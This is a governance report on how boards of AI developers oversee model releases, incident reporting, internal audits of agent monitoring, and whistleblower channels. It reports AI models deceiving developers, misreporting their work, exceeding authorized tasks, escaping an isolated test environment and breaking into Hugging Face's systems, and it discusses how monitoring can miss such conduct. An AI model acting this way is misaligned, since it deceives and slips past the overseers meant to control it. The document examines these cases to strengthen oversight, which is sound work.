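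If the January model were significantly more capable than every model whose main risks Anthropic had already analysed in public, the company would have to publish a separate analysis on releasing it. The seven-month wait therefore applies only if the company judges that the model is not a big improvement. Small improvements can add up. If each of five models is 10% better than the last on some scale, the fifth is 61% better than the model before the first, since 1.1⁵ = 1.61. But an analysis in a system card counts as a public analysis, so each card can reset the comparison, and no single model may ever look significantly more capable. A board could avoid this by having management compare each new model with those covered in the last full risk report.

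A different rule applies to models that only staff use. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose significantly greater risks, either from misalignment or from automating research, than those it has already analysed. Because the 30 days run from the determination, a slow decision postpones the deadline. Directors should ask when staff began using the model and when the determination was made.

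Anthropic promises to brief the trust regularly on training, test results, protections and risk analyses, though when it added this promise in April 2026 it did not say how often. The policy does not promise the board similar briefings, although directors can ask for them. Trustees could therefore hear about a worrying model before the directors do, even though only the directors could act on it. Giving one or two directors a standing invitation to the trust's briefings would be an easy way to solve this.

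### OpenAI's power to halt a release

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that Altman, or someone designated in his place, makes the final judgement on whether a model is safe enough to release.

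So far this resembles Anthropic's procedure. But OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025 gave the committee explicit authority to require stronger safety measures, including halting a release. The committee can do this even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, so its members don't have to prove that management broke a rule.

The committee belongs to the foundation and oversees safety across the whole company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, sits on the foundation's board but not the commercial one. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. He has evaluated frontier models for the US government, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. These appointments partly address the worry that the foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves, and they put people on the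 committee who can question a test result.

Kolter also testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had used its authority to delay model releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, calls this limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job. That seems fair, because delaying a release for more work is easier than refusing it for good, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how hard management argued against the delays.

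The best-known release that OpenAI stopped in 2026 is less helpful as evidence about the board. On September 28 the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. In internal tests the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It is unclear from public accounts whether the committee ordered this, agreed to it or heard about it afterwards. If management decided alone, its internal process worked well this time. But the committee's power matters most when management wants to release a model, and here management itself was explaining why the company shouldn't.

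Under the newer rules described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before it reaches customers. The company's determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. A committee member should ask for a list of the determinations that must come to the committee, since "may be" doesn't require anyone to send them.

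In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its models came close to the "critical" threshold for hacking ability. A company can have good reasons to change a threshold as a model approaches it, because that is when staff learn whether the threshold makes sense. But that is also when management has the most to gain from loosening it. The board should approve the new wording before anyone uses it to judge the model that prompted the change.

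### Stopping first and telling the board afterwards

Some decisions are too urgent to wait for a committee. In September 2026 an OpenAI model reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a staff member began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, resuming on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

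The board should let staff stop a model without asking permission, but it can insist on being told quickly. In a simulation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's upgraded monitoring could have raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. That would have left time to phone the committee's chair while engineers shut the models down.

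A board has more to contribute when the company wants to restart training. By then the emergency is over, staff have had days to find out what went wrong, and the delay is losing management money every day. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends deciding in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers one, and what must change before work resumes. A sensible rule would let a fairly junior person stop training but require a committee's approval to restart it.

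### The committees at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board has two members, Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. Sharma reports from the prospectus that the committee helps oversee the safety and security of models. Before each release, the Frontier Red Team examines whether the model could assist hackers. Depending on the result, the company may delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use.

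It is less clear whether the committee can insist on any of these. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate to leave such decisions to the board. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, so the trustees' role is closer to consultation.

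Neither committee member is an AI researcher, but both have useful experience. Narasimhan is a doctor who runs a drug company, where stopping a promising product because of a bad trial is routine. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and can presumably tell whether a delay is as expensive as management claims. The committee lacks someone like Kolter or Christiano, who could read an evaluation and notice that the testers had not tried very hard.

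Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff draw up a response plan when a test suggests that a model is nearing a dangerous level of ability. One or more councils, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council, then review and approve the plan. Company officials sit on these councils, and the framework gives Alphabet's directors no separate step in the process. An overseer should check the current version and ask which Alphabet board committee receives the councils' decisions.

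| Developer | Who decides whether a model is safe enough | What the directors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Receive risk reports after approval; approve those that lean on comparisons with rivals |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designated alternative | Require stronger safeguards or halt a release, through the foundation's committee |
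| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | No step of their own in the 2025 framework |

OpenAI's committee has the strongest formal position of the three. It can halt a release, but releases don't need its approval, so it depends on someone telling it about them in time. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

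### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. The Act lets each company choose the form of that governance, so a developer could satisfy it with a committee of executives and not mention the board.

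The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. The fine alone is not much of a deterrent. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

A company may also have more than one safety framework. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and the European Code of Practice, and it keeps its Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic also has a separate framework for legal compliance. A company could therefore break a promise in its better-known policy without breaching the published framework that the law enforces. Directors should have both documents and a list of the differences between them.

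New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them less time than California does to report an incident. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets binding duties under the AI Act.

| Rule | What the developer must report to the authorities | Deadline |
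|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | An incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

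The Code is most useful on internal responsibility. A signatory can meet its standard by giving oversight of the biggest risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and by making particular executives responsible for managing them. Another executive, who must not also run research or product development, supports and monitors that work. By this standard, a company whose chief executive leads research and has the last word on risk assessments needs someone else to do the monitoring.

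Developers must also send the authorities regular reports. SB 53 requires summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the Code requires a report on each covered model. Williams and Freund consider the contents broadly consistent with Anthropic's risk reports. A board should get copies of these filings, which are easy to forward and may be more carefully worded than an internal summary.

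None of these rules sets a separate deadline for telling directors about an incident, so the authorities could know before the board does. The legal definitions are also too narrow for a board's purposes. California counts a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. It counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The directors needed to know when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but nobody was injured, and lawyers could dispute whether the break-in fitted any of these categories.

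A board might therefore ask for a call within 24 hours if a model gets out of its test environment, reaches systems it has no permission to use, or interferes with monitoring. It could ask for the same if someone steals model weights or switches off a safeguard that the last report relied on. The 24 hours should start when an employee first suspects the event, because confirming it can take weeks.

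### Whether the board should have to approve

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require the board's approval before it deploys a model above a certain level of capability. They consider this a fairly small burden and think it would make the company meaningfully more accountable. The best reason to agree with them is that a director whose approval is required can simply ask for more evidence. If he were only notified of the decision, he would have to challenge a chief executive who had already made up his mind and had perhaps promised customers a date. Management also writes a more careful report when it needs the board's approval.

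The usual objection is delay. Sharma recommends having the chief financial officer work out what a 90-day delay would cost before the board considers a launch. For Anthropic a rough version is possible. The *Wall Street Journal*'s figures, which thezvi quotes, put its cloud computing agreements at about $450 billion over seven to ten years. If the payments were spread evenly, 90 days would come to

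$450 billion ÷ 10 × 90/365 = $11 billion

over the longer period, and about $16 billion over the shorter one. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Most of the computers would also stay busy with existing models, so the real loss would be smaller. Anthropic can afford to wait for its board, although a smaller developer with the same kind of contracts might not be able to.

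A delay can also let a less careful rival get ahead, which is the argument a chief executive is most likely to make. It may be correct, but it depends on a judgement about the industry and the company's purpose. Directors have as much to offer on that as engineers do, so the argument is a poor reason for leaving them out.

Limited expertise is a more serious problem. Suppose that 2 in every 100 proposed releases are dangerous, and that a competent committee would stop half of those while wrongly delaying 5% of the safe ones. Over 100 proposals, it would stop one dangerous release and delay about five safe ones. That is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than five times as much harm as a needless delay, as a catastrophic one plainly would. But if the committee couldn't tell dangerous releases from safe ones and held up 5% of all proposals, it would delay about 49 safe releases for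 each dangerous one it stopped, and management would soon have good reason to ignore it. A right of approval is therefore much more useful if the committee has at least one member who can interpret the evidence, or a technical adviser whom management didn't choose.

Approval can also blur responsibility. If a model causes harm, the chief executive can say that the board agreed to the release, and the directors can say that they relied on the chief executive. Directors who voted for a release may be slower to admit later that it was a mistake. A company can limit this by keeping management responsible for the model and holding directors responsible for how carefully they checked. The chief executive first signs a statement that the model is safe enough to release. The committee then votes on whether the evidence supports that statement, and each member records a reason.

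Board approval should be required only for the few decisions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a model much more capable than the last one, letting AI systems do research with little supervision, or restarting after a serious incident. A board that votes on every minor update will soon approve them all without reading them, and it should never have to vote on a repair that makes a model safer. For other releases, management could give the committee five working days' notice, during which any member could ask for a vote. This would still give the committee only a power to halt releases, but with enough warning to use it.

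Management will sometimes think it cannot wait, for example because a rival's model is already being used in attacks that the company's own model could help to stop. The rule can allow an override. Sharma would require whoever authorises it to be named and to record the reasons before the release.

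## Checking management's reports through internal audit

A committee that votes on a release needs to know whether management's report is reliable, but its members cannot retest the models themselves. Most listed companies handle this problem by employing internal auditors, who examine how the company manages its risks and tell the board what they find. Their head, usually called the chief audit executive, answers to a committee of the board and not to the chief executive. Auditors use the word "assurance" for an independent check of how far a board can trust what management reports.

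Schuett points out that AI researchers often use "internal audit" more loosely, for any inspection a company makes of its own systems. A safety team's tests of its company's model count as an internal audit in this sense, but the team is still part of management. Internal auditors in the strict sense don't build models, set safety limits or approve releases. If the safety team tests whether a model can break into a network, the auditors check how the team chose its tests, whether it ran them all, and whether the results in the board paper match the team's original results.

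### Who owns the risk and who checks it

Companies usually organise these checks using the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association. The first line is the people who make the product and are responsible for its risks, which at an AI developer means the researchers and engineers who train models and the teams that sell them. The second line, which normally includes safety, security and compliance staff, supports the first with expertise and challenges its decisions. The third line is the internal auditors, who take no part in the work and report to the board.

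Suppose engineers let AI agents edit the company's training code. The engineers should limit what the agents can access. A safety team writes the rules for those limits and monitors for breaches. Internal auditors check whether the limits exist and whether anyone is monitoring for breaches.

AI developers tend not to separate the first two lines clearly. Schuett notes that the people who build a model often run its evaluations during training, although a separate team may test it again before release. Safety researchers may build a safeguard and then judge how well it works. For each safeguard, a director can ask who would be embarrassed if it failed. The board should not have to rely on those people alone for assurance that the safeguard works.

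A team can look for faults without being independent of management. Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose job is to show how the company's methods of controlling its models could fail. Its members may well understand the evidence better than any auditor. But unless the head of such a team answers to the board, management can reassign its members when their findings become inconvenient.

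### Finding the claims that nobody has checked

A board may receive reports from a safety team, outside model testers, a firm that certifies computer security, and internal auditors. If they work separately, they may duplicate some checks and miss others, and directors get tired of reading. Combined assurance means coordinating these checks. A simple way to start is a table with a row for each claim the board relies on, as in this invented example.

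| Claim | Safety team | Outside testers | Security certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model cannot carry out a cyberattack unaided | Tests it | Test it | – |
| Thieves cannot easily copy the model weights | – | – | Checks it |
| The company monitors all internal use of AI agents | Runs the monitoring | – | – |

Two groups test the first claim, but no independent party checks the last. Real developers probably have a similar gap. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that developers' outside checks mostly covered particular model abilities and computer security, and largely left out the risks of using a model inside the company before its release.

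Internal auditors can also coordinate too closely with other checkers. Under professional standards, the chief audit executive should consider relying on other checkers' work. This saves effort, but several reports may then depend on the same unverified answers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report that Anthropic wrote in 2025 on the risk of its models sabotaging its work. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses about its assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them. An internal auditor who simply cited METR's review would add no further check, so auditors inside the company would do better to examine the evidence that METR did not see.

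### How far to trust a risk report

Schuett's main argument is that directors need two kinds of information from two people. A chief risk officer tells them how dangerous the company's models are. The chief audit executive tells them how reliable that assessment is, for instance by warning that the method for estimating the danger is flawed.

Auditors can check how the company evaluates its models. They can look for dangerous abilities it has never tested for by examining how it chooses its tests and what other developers test for. They can sit in when researchers interpret results, in case the researchers are inclined to play down a worrying one. They can also sit in when the company decides whether its protections meet its own safety framework, since the people deciding will want to avoid an expensive pause.

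Internal audit partly addresses Adams and Ferreira's concern that a chief executive tells a strict board less, because auditors can collect evidence without relying on the chief executive to be candid. Staff can also raise concerns with auditors in confidence.

Schuett admits that audits cause friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and delayed the model by further weeks or months. But he argues that haste is expensive too, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example is rather weak, because people who audit risk management would probably not have caught a wrong answer in a demo. A better reply is that auditors can do most of their work between releases, when it wouldn't delay a launch.

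A more serious limit is capture, in which executives gain informal influence over the auditors. For example, a chief executive can restrict the audit budget or hint that auditors who cause trouble won't get good jobs afterwards. The board should therefore appoint the chief audit executive, set the budget and meet the auditors without management present. Auditors paid in shares would have as much reason as other employees to hope for a clean report, so the board might pay them in cash.

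Internal audit also depends on skilled people, and Schuett sees few candidates who know both auditing and AI. He suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. AI tools can help auditors, but if the company's own model does the auditing, the board is again relying on the model's output to judge the model.

Research from other industries moderately supports internal audit. Schuett cites studies that link it to better financial performance, stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, and one by Steinbart and colleagues (2012) that found internal audits of computer systems can improve information security. Many of these findings are correlations, and a well-run company is more likely both to hire good auditors and to avoid fraud. Fraud is also common enough to count, whereas AI disasters are rare and nobody has comparable data on whether auditors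 make them less likely. The case for internal auditors at AI developers therefore rests mainly on the specific errors they could catch.

### Scope, access, staffing and frequency

A board that wants internal audit has to decide what the auditors will examine. Auditing the models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it takes scarce specialists, can hold up releases, and produces findings that go out of date quickly as models and methods of attack change. Auditing the systems around the models, such as access controls and monitoring, needs less specialised computer-audit skills and stays useful for longer. It can show that the company would notice an attack, but not how often attacks would succeed. Auditing governance (who decides, and on what information) is cheapest, but a company with good procedures can still have bad practices. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax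 had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but left a known weakness unpatched.

Gomez and colleagues sketch an internal audit plan that allots 100 days to an audit of cyber evaluations and 80 days to an audit of incident response. If these are days of one auditor's time, a team of five could do about eleven 100-day audits a year. The chief audit executive has to propose which audits to prioritize, and the board approves the plan.

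The board must also decide how much the auditors may see. Policies and organisation charts show only what the company intends. Written procedures show whether a safeguard could work, but auditors need interviews and incident records to learn whether staff follow them. At Boeing, audits connected with the 737 MAX found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures, which an auditor who read only the documents would have missed. To vouch for a model's behaviour, auditors may also need test data, logs and sometimes the model weights, but giving more people access to the weights gives thieves more people to target. One solution is a clean room, a secure environment where auditors can examine material but cannot copy it out. If the company still refuses access, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain to the board how the missing evidence weakens their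 conclusions.

The auditors can be employees, an outside firm or a mixture. Employees learn how the company works and keep its secrets inside, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Someone who has moved from a safety team should not audit safeguards they recently helped to design. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it knows less about the systems, needs sensitive material sent to it, and may be selling consultancy to the managers it audits. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists, which seems right for a company with so much sensitive information to protect from theft. A young company could still begin with an outside firm, as the British bank Monzo did in 2018 before moving most of the work in-house by 2024.

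Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. That is slow for an AI developer, because major models come out roughly every 110 days and three could appear between audits. More frequent audits take safety staff away from the work the board wants done well. A quick review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks. Automated checks can run continuously, but somebody has to audit them. A sensible compromise is to audit governance yearly, automate the checks on monitoring and access, and revise the audit plan every quarter, which takes little time from anyone but the chief audit executive.

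### Testing the claim that all agent use is monitored

Suppose management tells the board that the company monitors all internal use of AI agents. The auditors first have to settle what this means. "All" might leave out contractors, or agents that other agents have started. "Monitors" might mean only that a log exists. The auditors decide to count a session as monitored if the company has a complete log of it and the monitoring system has processed that log. They choose September as the test period.

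Next, the auditors need a list of every session in September from a source that the monitoring team doesn't run. Agents use computing power, so the records used to assign chips to jobs and charge departments for them should include every session. The auditors extract these records themselves, compare the total computing time with the total that the data centres metered, and look for an explanation of any difference.

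The auditors then draw 300 sessions at random, without telling the monitoring team in advance which ones, and trace each to its log. A missing log counts as an exception even if the team has a good excuse, and the auditors may not replace that session with another. They report every exception to the board, along with its cause if they can find it.

If all 300 sessions pass, the board can be fairly confident that few sessions on the list went unmonitored. If 1% of them had, the chance of drawing 300 without hitting one would be

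(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ = 4.9%.

A higher failure rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so auditors can report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a clean sample, dividing 3 by the number of sessions gives the approximate upper limit. Bigger samples or a few failures change the limit as follows.

| Sessions sampled | Failures found | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
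|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Even 1% of sessions may be too many to leave unmonitored. If staff and agents ran 100,000 sessions in September, up to about 1,000 could have been missed, so saying that "all" were monitored would still be an exaggeration.

The calculation is valid only if the auditors sample from a complete list of sessions. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 sessions ran on a research cluster that nobody had connected to the monitoring system. If the auditors take their list from the monitoring system, it will contain only the 90,000 sessions that have logs. They will then find a log for every session they sample, however large the sample, while 10% of sessions go unmonitored. With the full list, a sample of only 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one unmonitored session.

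Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development activities in one place and use AI to search them for problems. This archive would be very useful to auditors, but they would still need a list of sessions from another source, because they couldn't use the archive to find sessions that never reached it. If the computing records leave, say, 2% of agents' time unexplained, the board should assume that roughly 3% of use could be unmonitored, even if the auditors find no problems in their sample.

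A random sample may also miss the sessions that matter most. If only one session in 1,000 has permission to change training code, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none of them. The auditors could instead check every such session, since there would be only about 100 in September.

This audit measures how much agent use passes through the monitoring system, not whether the system detects bad behaviour. The OpenAI reviewing model that detected possible misbehaviour but raised no alert might have passed it. To test effectiveness, the auditors could insert staged sessions in which an agent misbehaves, and count how many lead a person to respond. If 45 out of 50 did, the board would know that the system catches about 90% of misbehaviour like that in the staged sessions, though an agent that was trying to hide would be harder to catch.

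### What developers have in place

In 2024 Schuett found no public information indicating that any frontier developer had an internal audit function. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was checking developers' internal controls as a whole, or whether developers complied with their own safety frameworks. A company could have an internal audit team without announcing it. Alphabet, Meta and, since November 2026, Anthropic are listed companies, so they very probably have internal auditors of some kind. A director should ask whether those auditors' plan has ever included an AI evaluation or a safeguard, and which board committee receives the findings. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are expected to have somebody assess how they manage the biggest risks and report to the board, but the Code does not require an audit team.

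In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to regularly review how it is carrying out the policy and, about once a year, to pay a third party to review whether it followed the main procedures. The policy does not assign the internal review to anyone or require that the results of either review go to the board. If the Responsible Scaling Officer ran the internal review, that officer would be checking their own work.

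In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found several lapses. It had finished some evaluations three days late and had changed some of its autonomy tests without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required it to. Its tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. The missing techniques deserved the most attention because, without them, a low score is hard to interpret.

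Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses, but the company itself discovered them, judged how serious they were and then relaxed the deadline it had missed. An internal auditor could have given the board a separate opinion on all of this. The yearly outside review is more independent, but as of late May 2026 Anthropic's public log of policy updates listed no completed review. Anthropic doesn't promise in the policy to publish the results, so it may have commissioned a review privately.

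The outside review also covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer can confirm that a risk report came out within six months and reached the directors, without considering whether its conclusion was right. This check is still useful, because a skipped step is a fact that management will find hard to explain away. Because Anthropic revises the policy often, the reviewer has to compare each decision with the version in force at the time.

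Anthropic's board could make the promised internal review close to a real audit without rewriting much of the policy. It would need to appoint the reviewer, let that person choose what to test, and have the findings sent to its safety and risk committee before the chief executive can edit them.

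## Giving staff a route to the board that bypasses their managers

Internal auditors test the claims they have thought of, but an engineer may know about a problem that nobody has thought to check. If she tells only her manager, several people have to pass the news on before it reaches the board, and any of them can stop it without meaning harm.

Suppose an engineer notices that nobody is monitoring one of the computer clusters on which her company tests new models. Her team lead agrees that this is a problem but may assume that the security team already knows. If he does pass it on, the head of testing may put it ninth on a list of things to fix, and a more senior executive may cut the list to five, which would leave the problem out. The chief executive, if told, may prefer to wait until the problem is fixed before telling the board.

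Suppose each of these four people passes on a serious concern with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the board is

0.8⁴ = 41%.

Now suppose the engineer also has a direct route to a director, which works half the time whatever her managers do. The board misses the concern only if both routes fail, so the chance that it hears rises to

1 − (1 − 0.41) × (1 − 0.5) = 70%.

Halving the rate at which all four managers drop concerns would achieve slightly less (0.9⁴ = 66%), and would probably be much harder.

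The calculation assumes that the two routes fail for unrelated reasons, which is often wrong. An engineer who is afraid of losing her job may tell neither her manager nor a director. Both routes may also depend on the same person, for instance if whoever runs the direct route asks the executive who dropped a concern whether it matters. In the worst case, every concern that gets past the managers would also have arrived by the direct route, and the board hears only 50% of concerns. But people may also turn to a director because their manager ignored them. If the direct route carried only concerns that managers had dropped, the board would hear 91%. A board should care less about how many reports it gets than about whether they include concerns its managers had dropped.

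### Who receives a report, and what happens to it

Staff at Anthropic can report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name. They can choose among recipients including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The company promises to investigate promptly, document what it finds and protect the person who reported.

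Anthropic's board gets a quarterly update on all these reports, including those the company could not substantiate. This is probably the most useful of the rules, because directors can see what management dismissed. The board hears sooner only if the company decides a report is both substantiated and a material safety risk, so a slow investigation could keep an urgent report from the board for up to three months. The policy has no matching rule for a report about the chief executive, and the executives who receive reports presumably work for him. An employee who thinks Anthropic is following its policy but still taking too much risk would have to raise this some other way.

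OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes an anonymous "Integrity Line" and separate procedures for misconduct and AI safety concerns. If someone alleges misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of a safety policy, the company aims to reply within two business days, investigates, and normally gives an update within 30 days. If someone raises an "AI safety concern", such as weak safeguards or gaps in the launch process, the compliance team discusses it with experts and may then send it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it.

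OpenAI's reason is that people can disagree about safety in good faith and that settling such disagreements takes a lot of context. Its compliance team therefore asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, a sensible test for people who can't judge the science. But the experts the team consults may work for the executive whose decision is in question. A committee member could ask for a list of every safety concern that the compliance team closed without escalating, with a one-sentence explanation for each.

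Other companies have disclosed less. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to a public policy, xAI and Anthropic said theirs were not public, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic has published its rules on breaches of its scaling policy, but an employee would need to know more than those rules.

Anonymity protects staff less when only five people know about a fault, because their manager can guess who reported it. It also makes follow-up harder, though OpenAI's line lets the company put questions to an anonymous reporter. A board may do better to arrange meetings from which nobody could infer that a particular employee had complained. Twice a year, for example, two directors could meet a dozen people drawn at random from the testing and security teams, one at a time and without managers. If a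 tenth of those teams knew about a serious problem, the chance of picking at least one of them would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. In 2024 OpenAI said it held regular question-and-answer sessions with its board, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Staff can see who the directors are at such sessions, but few would use one to accuse their boss of recklessness.

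A promise not to retaliate is hard to enforce. AIWI, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that an internal policy usually gives American employees no legal rights, because their contracts let the company dismiss them at will. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. A company therefore can't assume that a hotline keeps the people who use it safe, although the figure doesn't prove that reporting internally is more dangerous than going outside, since most people probably try their own company first.

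### From non-disparagement agreements to whistleblower law

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to disparage it, and its exit documents said those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI dropped the condition once it became public and said it had never taken such shares from anyone. Such a threat, even if never carried out, can silence the people who know most about a company and no longer depend on it for a salary.

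That June, current and former AI company employees published an open letter asking for an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators and for an end to non-disparagement agreements that covered concerns about risk. OpenAI replied that it already had its hotline and a Safety and Security Committee, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to Sam Altman that such agreements might be stopping staff from talking to regulators.

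Anthropic now promises that any non-disparagement clause it offers will not prevent people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. Disclosure matters because a director who interviews a former employee needs to know whether that person is free to answer.

California's SB 53 makes some of this compulsory. Large developers must give employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous internal process for reporting a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation, and at least once a quarter it must share the reports and its responses with all officers and directors except any accused in the report. OpenAI's compliance team therefore may not keep such a report from the directors.

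| Channel | Who can use it | Who gets the report first | When directors hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, breaches of its scaling policy | Staff | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a director if it concerns the officer | Every quarter, or promptly if substantiated and serious |
| OpenAI, AI safety concerns | Staff, contractors and others who work for it | The compliance team | If the compliance team escalates it |
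| SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents | Whoever runs the company's anonymous process | At least every quarter |

SB 53 also forbids a developer to punish these employees for reporting such a danger or breach to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developer can't use a contract to prevent these reports either. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

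The protection has large gaps. A salesperson who notices that a customer is misusing a model probably doesn't count as someone who manages the risk of critical incidents. Reports to journalists and outside safety groups aren't covered. The Act also defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An engineer worried about something smaller would be protected only when reporting a breach of the Act or under California's general whistleblower law.

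Congress is considering a broader law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees, former employees and contractors who disclose security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. They would have six years to bring a claim but would get no reward. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and it was still pending in early November (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so a new version would need their support.

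Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the existing protection. Introduced in the House in July 2026, it would replace state safety laws for frontier models, including California's, with federal rules, according to one sponsor's office cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A company that relies on SB 53 for its reporting channel should check whether the final text keeps the whistleblower rules, and could write them into its own policy now.

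### The warnings before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no further protections. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report, adds that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that executives dismissed them or acted too slowly.

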